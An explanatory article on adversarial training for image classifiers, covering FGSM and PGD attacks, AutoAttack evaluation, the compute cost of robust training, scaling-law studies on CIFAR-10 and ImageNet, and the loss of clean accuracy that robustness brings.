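# Adversarial training on worst-case inputs: its cost, its effect on accuracy, and ways to make it cheaper

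## What it means to train on worst-case inputs

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model more reliable on the inputs most likely to fool it. During training, a search procedure alters each input, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's error as much as it can. The model then learns from the altered input paired with the correct answer. The search multiplies the computation that training requires, and the finished model usually does worse on ordinary inputs. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "frog" or "truck", and much of what they know about these drawbacks comes from that work.

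### Altered inputs and natural edge cases

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the model's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in the direction that would. That is roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference. GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This way of altering an input in one step is called the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM.

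Such small changes can do so much damage because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If it has *n* inputs and its weights have average size *m*, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε × *m* × *n*. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same to happen in them.

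An edge case is a rare or extreme input on which a model is likely to fail, and many occur naturally, without an attacker. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unaltered photographs of this kind and named the collection ImageNet-A. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 pictures and removed those that ResNet-50, a common but now old network, classified correctly. They narrowed the remaining 8,925 to 1,452 for variety, then picked 80 by hand. People label about 90% of the collection correctly. DenseNet-121, another old network, which wasn't used to select the images, labeled about 2% correctly. Some of the errors came from the background, since classifiers associated snow with shovels, for instance. Others are harder to explain, such as the classification of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel.

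Hendrycks and colleagues call these photographs "natural adversarial examples". The name is reasonable, but it obscures a difference that matters for training. Adversarial training usually makes small changes to the colour values of training images, and such changes can't turn a picture of a dragonfly seen from above into one of a dragonfly half hidden by a leaf.

Even a developer with no enemies has a reason to care about attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. A deliberate search for failures might expose the fault. If a capable attacker tries to break the system and fails, that is good evidence that chance will not break it either,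 at least within the limits the attacker worked under.

### What the attacker may do

Those limits make up the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no restrictions could replace the picture or tamper with the network's weights. Goals vary by application. Someone attacking a photo classifier may be content with any wrong label, whereas the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and hardly about the reverse.

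For images, researchers usually limit the attacker's capability with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Most work on adversarial training measures the change by its largest single component (the ℓ∞ norm), so the attacker may change every colour value at once, but none by more than ε. A digital picture stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

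This rule is artificial, and Carlini and colleagues themselves call it highly limited and a poor match for real threats. Someone writing malware, for example, needs the malicious behaviour to survive the changes but doesn't need the changes to be small. They defend the rule because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing such a test is therefore something like a minimum requirement, and is little evidence that a model can resist attacks outside the budget.

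The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. Black-box attacks are more practical, but researchers mostly test against white-box ones. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), the main reason is that full knowledge permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement of a defence.

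Secrecy is also weak protection. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes a defender who publishes only the winning label and hides the probabilities, so that an attacker cannot see which small changes help. Every picture that fooled the model before still fools it. The attacker can train a substitute model on the defended model's answers and find adversarial examples for the substitute, which very often fool the original as well.

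### Datasets and scores

Four collections of labelled pictures recur in this field.

- **CIFAR-10:** Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training and 10,000 for testing.
- **CIFAR-100:** the same format, with 100 classes of 600 images each.
- **Tiny-ImageNet:** Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 100,000 images in 200 classes, shrunk to 64×64 pixels.
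- **ImageNet:** for the 2012 version of the standard competition set, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give 1,000 classes and 1,431,167 annotated images.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it depends heavily on both. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. At a budget of 8/255, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and 45.8% against twenty steps. Any attack can miss an altered image that the model would misclassify, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value,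 and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

For years this made published results hard to compare. PGD, the most popular test, uses the gradient to change the input in the direction that raises the model's error fastest. When the model's confidence in the right label is close enough to 100%, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this by dividing a published CIFAR-10 model's raw outputs by a constant. This changed none of the model's decisions, but much of its apparent robustness disappeared.

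Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. Two are improved versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and maximize different measures of error. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label. Square Attack queries the model up to 5,000 times per image, without access to its internals. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

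AutoAttack has since become the standard test, although Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on it. They also invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to particular models, because developers could otherwise tune a defence to AutoAttack's four fixed attacks.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the default budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time. This is a fair point about realism, but a much less persuasive case for using detectors in place of robust models. An attacker who knew about a detector would try to evade it, which AutoAttack does not do. NIST cites work that bypassed ten detection methods, and other work that found detection as hard as building a robust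 classifier.

### Why no training run can cover every case

If small changes fool a model, one might want to train it on all of them. The arithmetic rules this out. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 values in total. Under a budget of 8/255, each value can stay where it is, rise by up to 8 levels or fall by up to 8, which makes 17 possibilities (fewer for values near the ends of the scale). The possibilities multiply, so a single image has up to

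$$17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$$

variants. An image made only of values at the very ends of the scale, where each can move in just one direction, would still have about $10^{2931}$. For one Tiny-ImageNet picture the figure is up to about $10^{15120}$. By comparison, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, spent a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations on the whole training of a CIFAR-10 model that set the record at the time, 74% under AutoAttack. No foreseeable improvement in hardware closes a gap like that.

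Training on a random sample of the variants is feasible, but it barely helps. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After ordinary training, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. A network of the same kind trained on FGSM images misclassified 17.9%.

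The difference arises because random changes mostly cancel out in the weighted sum, while the attacker's changes all push the total in the same direction. With 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, the worst-case shift is about 55 times the typical random one, so a random sample almost never contains anything close to the harmful variants.

Adversarial training therefore searches for one bad variant of a training image at a time. It looks for a change within the budget that greatly raises the error, then trains on the changed image. The model has changed by the time the same image comes up again, so the search has to start over.

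### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote this procedure as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem gives *W*, the largest error that an allowed change can cause on a single image:

$$W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The outer problem is the training itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[W(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

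Here *x* is an input image and *y* its correct label. δ is a perturbation, a list of changes added to the image's values, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the budget allows, such as all those that change no value by more than 8/255. θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner "max" finds the allowed perturbation that gives the current model the highest loss on this image. $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst loss over image-label pairs drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution the data come from. The outer "min" finds the parameters that minimize this average. Ordinary training solves the same problem with δ fixed at zero.

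The formula is appealing because it covers every attack within the budget, including ones nobody has invented. If the worst loss on an image is small, none of its $10^{3780}$ variants fools the model. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. In practice, PGD approximates it with a handful of small steps, and a variant that this search misses may still fool the model.

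Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD's search works well. For individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were tightly clustered, without outliers. They conclude that an attacker who relies on gradients is unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they grant that isolated perturbations with higher loss may exist. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, implies that under certain smoothness conditions, a training step computed at the single worst variant also reduces the worst-case loss as a whole. Neural networks do not strictly meet those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

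The formula keeps the label *y* fixed while δ varies, which assumes that no change within the budget can alter what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this assumption in a small study by showing people the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best model. They estimate that around 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to the participants. If that estimate is roughly right, human accuracy on this test is about 90%, and a model's score is better compared with 90% than with 100%.

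### In what sense the method is brute force

In February 2017, four months before Mądry and colleagues published their objective, an OpenAI post co-written by Goodfellow described adversarial training as "a brute force solution" in which developers "simply generate a lot of adversarial examples" and train the model not to be fooled by each of them.

This description of the strategy is accurate in that the method does not depend on any theory of why a model fails. It produces many failures and corrects them one by one, so any robustness it achieves comes from computation. The same post contrasts it with defensive distillation, which trains a model on the probabilities produced by an earlier model to try to smooth away the directions an attacker would exploit. The description is wrong in the stricter sense of trying every possibility, because adversarial training is a directed search that covers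 only a tiny part of the space. Carlini and colleagues use "brute force enumeration" in this stricter sense, and say it is possible in theory but usually intractable in practice.

OpenAI also wrote that an attacker with more computing power could easily break both defences. This proved true of distillation, which an attack by Carlini and Wagner defeated. Adversarial training has lasted better. In 2020 Croce and Hein counted it among the few approaches that nobody had defeated, and NIST lists it as one of three classes of defence that have proved resilient. It has lasted partly because the searches used in training got stronger. When Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step FGSM examples at the 8/255 budget, the networks learned to handle those examples but had no resistance to PGD.

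## Where the computing cost comes from

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training for two reasons. First, the search for a bad variant of each picture makes the network process that picture many times before each weight update. With the usual ten-step PGD attack, this multiplies the computation in a training step by about nine. Second, robustness requires larger networks and far more pictures than ordinary accuracy does, which multiplies the computation again. At the current record for CIFAR-10, this second multiplier is about a hundred times as large as the first.

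### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of labelled pictures, typically 1,024 or 2,048 of them. For each picture, the training program does the following:

1. Shift every colour value by a random amount within the budget.
2. Run the network on the shifted picture and compute the gradient, which gives, for every colour value, how the loss would change if that value rose slightly.
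3. Move every value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has now moved too far from the original picture to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection in PGD's name.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the new picture until the attack has taken ten steps.
6. Update the network's weights so that it does better on the final picture, with the original label.

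If $\delta^{t}$ is the total change to the picture after *t* attack steps, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$\delta^{t}=\operatorname{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}L(\theta,\,x+\delta^{t-1},\,y)\big)\Big)$$

Here ∇ is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its direction for each value (+1 or −1), α is the step size, and "proj" projects the result back into the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Bartoldson and colleagues use a step of 2/255 with the common budget of 8/255. Suppose the random start raises one colour value by 3 levels, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The next three steps take the value to +5, +7 and +9, and the projection cuts the +9 back to +8. Ten steps of 2 levels add up to 20, and the allowed range is only 16 levels wide, so a value that starts at the wrong end can reach the other.

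The ten steps must run one after another, because each step computes its gradient on the picture that the previous step produced. Extra processors can attack more pictures at once, but they can't run the ten steps for one picture in parallel.

### Why the cost is nine times and not eleven

An ordinary training step consists of a forward pass, in which the network computes its answer, and a backward pass, which traces the error back through the layers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, because at each layer it computes both how the error depends on the layer's input and how it depends on the layer's weights. An ordinary step therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

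The simplest way to estimate the attack's compute is to count one forward and one full backward pass for each step. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses this method. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ten attack steps equal 30 forward passes and the weight update adds 3. The total of 33 is eleven times the compute of an ordinary training step.

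Bartoldson and colleagues ran a software counter on their own training code and got a total equivalent to 27 forward passes. Their total is lower because the attack changes only the picture, so it doesn't need the gradients of the weights. Each of its backward passes therefore takes as much computation as one forward pass instead of two, and the ten attack steps take 20 instead of 30. An ordinary weight update would bring the total to 23. The other 4 come from their loss function, TRADES, which compares the network's output on the attacked picture with its output on the original. The attack needs one extra forward pass to get the original's output, and the weight update processes two versions of every picture, which doubles its computation from 3 to 6.

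| Cost in forward passes | Ordinary training | Simple count | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the original, for the attack | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten attack steps | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Weight update | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 3 | 33 | 27 |
| Multiple of an ordinary step | 1 | 11 | 9 |

The figure of nine applies to one recipe. With *k* attack steps, the multiple is (2*k* + 7)/3 under TRADES and (2*k* + 3)/3 without it. A one-step attack without TRADES takes about 1.7 times as much computation as ordinary training, which explains why so much work on reducing that computation tries to use fewer steps.

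### Larger networks and more pictures

Comparing two training runs shows the second multiplier most clearly. Most CIFAR-10 work uses a network design called WideResNet. A WideResNet-28-10 has 28 layers, ten times as wide as those in the basic version, and 36 million weights. The RobustBench leaderboard lists an ordinarily trained one with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues measured one forward pass through this network at 10.5 billion arithmetic operations (FLOPs). An ordinary run of 100 epochs (passes through the 50,000 training pictures) would take about $1.6\times10^{17}$ FLOPs.

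Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record network, which has 366 million weights, on 500 million pictures. They found that their runs took about 7,822 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of pictures. For this network that comes to $1.4\times10^{21}$ operations, about 9,000 times as many as the ordinary run. The attack contributes a factor of nine, the larger network a factor of ten and the additional pictures a factor of a hundred.

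(The constant 7,822 looks alarming beside the 6 × *N* × *D* that people use to estimate the cost of training language models. Only a factor of nine in the difference comes from the attack. The rest arises because a WideResNet applies each weight at many positions in the picture.)

A robust classifier needs more weights than an ordinary one because it has to give the same correct answer for a picture and every variant of it within the budget, so the boundaries between its classes must bend around all of those variants. Learning where the boundaries should go also takes more examples. CIFAR-10 doesn't have enough, so the record run used seven generated pictures for every real one.

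### What ten times the compute buys

Debenedetti and colleagues wanted to know how far spending alone could carry robustness. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, which took more than 10,000 hours of processor time on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. The largest had 266 million weights. They varied the number of attack steps from one to ten, along with the loss function, the length of training and several other choices, and gave some of the networks a million synthetic pictures. They then divided the range of training costs into 19 bins, took the best AutoAttack score in each bin and fitted a curve through those scores:

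$$\text{robust accuracy}=C\times\text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, so a network at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Electricity costs followed a similar curve with an exponent of 0.95, so the same increase in compute would multiply the power bill by about nine.

I would not lean hard on the exact exponent.

The fitted exponent of 0.01 is given to one significant figure, so its unrounded value could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015, and the gain from ten times the compute could be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.5%. The runs span only two orders of magnitude in compute, and Debenedetti and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat them, so the fit has no confidence intervals. They also failed to reproduce a leading recipe's reported 63.58%, getting 59.92% from what should have been the same set-up. The 3.7-point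 gap is more than twice the gain their curve predicts from ten times the compute.

A bigger problem is that the curve describes only the training recipes they tried, and better recipes can far exceed its predictions. The network that scored 59.92% was a WideResNet-70-16 trained for 400 epochs with a million synthetic images. RobustBench lists another WideResNet-70-16 at 70.69%, trained for 2,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images from a better generator. According to the curve, an improvement of that size should take about 15 million times the compute, but it took about five times as much. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a hint of this in their own results, where networks trained with synthetic data gained much more from extra compute than networks trained without it.

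### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues therefore made the data part of the formula. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven generator settings that differed in quality, as measured by FID. FID is the statistical difference between generated and real pictures, so lower is better and zero is a perfect match. The networks saw almost every picture only once, so a longer run meant more new data. The study took more than 230 runs and $10^{22}$ operations.

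For perfect synthetic data, their main fit is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

*L* is the loss on test pictures, clean and attacked combined. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and the second is the loss from having too few training pictures. Both shrink towards zero as the budget grows, but the constant 0.48 remains. A second fit converts loss into robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × *L*. With unlimited weights and pictures, *L* would be 0.48, which gives a robust accuracy of about 90%.

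The formula's two exponents are nearly equal, so a developer with more compute should enlarge the network and the dataset at roughly the same rate. The previous record holders' network was too large for the amount of data. With the same training compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size, with 79 million weights, and scored 71.59%, about a point higher. Some of the compute in the second multiplier was therefore wasted. They also estimate that halving the network from its ideal size, and training it on more pictures to compensate, adds only about 10% to the training compute. This is worthwhile for a model that will run many times after training, because a smaller network uses less compute on each run. With more training compute, they reached their record of 73.71%.

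Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute closes only about a quarter of the remaining gap to the ceiling. With perfect data, $10^{21}$ operations would give about 78%, $10^{22}$ about 81%, and $10^{30}$ about 89%. Bartoldson and colleagues say it would take $10^{30}$ operations to match human performance. That is 700 million times the compute used in their record run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

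Perfect data does not exist. For one of the best generators in the study, the constant in the formula is 0.56 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%.

### People and the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues' study of human labelling is also relevant to the 90% ceiling. It suggested that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label. The study used the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the record network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

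The people labelled 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 test pictures correctly, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4's figure is 85.31%.

The 10% estimate is based on this average error. The researchers also used a stricter rule, which counted a picture as valid if two of the four labellers, or one who was confident, got it right. By that rule, 727 pictures (about 7% of the test) were invalid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the others, no clear object remained. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the people's to 96.46%.

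The study is small, and the labellers were hardly independent of it. They also mislabelled at least a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack can't explain all of their errors. Still, 727 pictures are too many to dismiss, and some attacks within the standard budget clearly change what a picture shows.

The close match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because AutoAttack made these pictures to fool one particular network, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that found people are more easily fooled by pictures made to fool a robust network than by those made to fool an ordinary one. If that trend continues, attacks on a better network would produce more invalid pictures, and the human score would drop below 90%.

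The same fault may waste some of the computation used for training. In one example, the ten-step training attack altered an image of a horse so that people could take it for either a horse or a dog, and the network would then have learned to call it a horse. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### How far the curves can be trusted

Bartoldson and colleagues' formula remains accurate when extrapolated a short way beyond the data used to fit it. It predicts their record-setting network's accuracy to within about one percentage point, even though that network trained on five times as many images as the largest runs in the main fit.

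The figure of $10^{30}$ is an extrapolation almost nine orders of magnitude beyond any run in the study. The researchers also fitted a second formula, which handles poor data better and has a constant of 0.52 for perfect data. That puts the ceiling at about 87%, so no amount of compute would reach 90%. A difference of 0.04 in one fitted constant thus changes the estimate from 3,000 years on a supercomputer to never. The number of years is therefore close to meaningless, but it is safe to conclude that WideResNets trained in this way won't reach human level through scale alone.

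The two studies give roughly similar estimates of the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute. Debenedetti and colleagues' curve gives about 1.5 points, and Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives about 2.5 with the data available to them.

In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, a design that cuts a picture into patches and learns how they relate. Training their larger model for 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its AutoAttack accuracy from 72.17% to 74.97%, a gain of 2.8 points for five times the compute. That is somewhat better than either scaling curve suggests, but still slow. The model also beat Bartoldson and colleagues' record with fewer weights and a sixth as many distinct synthetic pictures, of slightly lower quality. Neither scaling study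 could have predicted this, because both had tested only WideResNets.

Progress on CIFAR-10 has otherwise been modest. In April 2026 the 73.71% network still ranked first on RobustBench, which did not list Wu and colleagues' model. With an add-on, that network had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a tailored attack cut the score to 73.10%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised a WideResNet-28-10's score from 67.31% to 67.86% by adding a new training signal.

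Scaling up has worked better on ImageNet, where the pictures are larger and researchers can use real photographs from the web. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a model with a billion weights, up from a previous maximum of about 200 million, on about a billion pictures. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 4/255, reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous best. They kept the computation manageable by using a one-step attack on shrunken pictures for most of the training, and three-step attacks on full-size pictures only in a short final stage.

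In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) did something similar with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. To limit compute, earlier groups had only fine-tuned a finished CLIP on ImageNet, and their best model scored 42.5% under attack at 4/255. Adversarial training from the start, on web data, raised this to 60.0%. Both projects changed the network, the data and the training recipe together, and neither fitted a curve, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from compute. Their results do give a reason to doubt that CIFAR-10's exponents apply elsewhere.

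Scale without adversarial training does not have this effect. OpenAI's original CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures and classified 76.6% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, but 0% under the same attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger models resist attacks better, with the attack success rate falling by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in model size. But its tests use inputs such as random noise, masks and natural corruptions, which are much easier to withstand than a search for the worst case.

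These studies all measure how much robustness extra compute adds. For a developer whose models keep growing, it may matter more how the compute needed for a fixed level of robustness grows with model size. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated this for text classifiers built on Pythia, a family of language models, using data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). The adversarial training compute needed to push the attack's success rate below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much. The compute for the original training grows faster, so adversarial training becomes a smaller share of the total. However, the 10% target assumes an attacker of fixed strength, and Canale notes that in the 2024 study, extra compute improved attacks more than it improved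 adversarial training.

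## How much ordinary accuracy is lost, and why

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The loss averages about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and is larger on CIFAR-100. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some argue that robustness and accuracy conflict in the data themselves, so no training method could avoid the loss. Others blame too little training data or classifiers that are too simple, both of which could in principle be fixed.

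### The size of the loss

Papers on robust models typically report the new model's clean and robust accuracy, but not what the same network would have scored after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard.

Bunzel compared robust models with several reference points. Some came from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results: the best ordinary model, the median one, and the best one up to the year the robust model appeared. These comparisons show how far robust models trail the state of the art, but the gap reflects differences in network design as well as the accuracy lost to adversarial training. Comparing a robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture is a better way to measure that loss alone.

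| Test | Budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to matched model | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, total change limited | 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

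The gaps are means in percentage points. The attack in the second row is weaker because it limits the overall (Euclidean) length of the change instead of its largest component.

About half of the matches (94 of 184) are approximate, because Bunzel found no published ordinary score for the exact design. For instance, WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. The exact matches on that dataset give nearly the same gap, so the approximation has little effect on it.

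The CIFAR-100 figure is less reliable. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, scores 20.21 points below its match. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is exactly the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the comparison probably uses a CIFAR-10 score by mistake. The 14.0-point gap from exact matches is more reliable than the headline 17.5, though it comes from only ten models.

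The averages also pool models from 2018 to 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, about two points below the typical matched baseline of 96%. This comparison somewhat understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the leading models trained on extra images that the baselines did not have. The ImageNet gap may also be too small, because many of its baselines use older training recipes, although improved ones exist.

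A cleaner measurement trains one network several times and changes only the budget. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, did this on CIFAR-10 with a fairly narrow network:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 92.2% | – |
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% |

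The loss grows from 2.6 points to 12.6 as the budget rises. Leaving half the pictures in each training batch unaltered raised clean accuracy at 8/255 to 84.7%, but robust accuracy fell to 37.6%. On MNIST's handwritten digits, where a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range is mild, adversarial training did not reduce accuracy (99.36% against 99.31%). The loss is therefore common but not universal, and an explanation has to cover why it occurs in some cases and not in others.

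### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues offered the best-known argument that the loss can be unavoidable. They invented a classification task simple enough to analyse completely. Each case has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- One reliable feature equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%, and −*y* otherwise.
- Each of *d* weak features is a random number from a bell curve with mean η*y* and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

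With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Their average is far more informative, because averaging 10,000 independent numbers shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The average has mean 0.03*y*, three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will rely on this average, since the reliable feature matches the label only 95% of the time.

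Now suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.06, which is hardly noticeable compared with the natural spread of 1. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label changes the mean of the average from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, so the classifier that was right 99.9% of the time is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, and a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 95% with or without the attack. Robustness in this task therefore lowers clean accuracy by almost five points.

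One might hope that some cleverer combination of the features would do better on both counts. Tsipras and colleagues proved that none can. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker may move each feature by at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95 the fraction is 19, so 99% clean accuracy permits at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% permits at most 76%.

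In 5 of every 100 clean cases, the reliable feature has the wrong sign and the weak features come from the correct class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most one error per 100 cases, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most one of those five. The attack gives every case the weak features of the opposite class. In 95 of 100 cases, the reliable feature is then right and the weak ones are wrong. The classifier can't distinguish these cases from the five clean ones in which the features disagree, so it follows the reliable feature in at most a fifth of them and is right in at most 19 of the 95.

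The bound applies to every classifier, regardless of its size or the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training produces a robust classifier in this setting. With slightly stronger weak features (a mean of 0.04 in the example above), a standard linear classifier scores over 99% on clean cases and under 1% under attack after ordinary training. Adversarial training sets the weights of all the weak features to zero, and the classifier then scores 95% on both.

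This argument holds only for tasks where the reliable feature is imperfect and the attack is strong enough to reverse all the other features. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that the changes allowed in practice are meant to be imperceptible. If people can classify the altered pictures as well as the originals, then a person is already an accurate and robust classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this objection and pointed out that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because people ignore the fragile features that networks use.

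The objection is also weaker than it sounds at a budget of 8/255, because the labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that attacks of that size change what some CIFAR-10 pictures show.

### Fragile features in real pictures

Do photographs contain anything like the weak features? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found good evidence that they do. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst allowed change:

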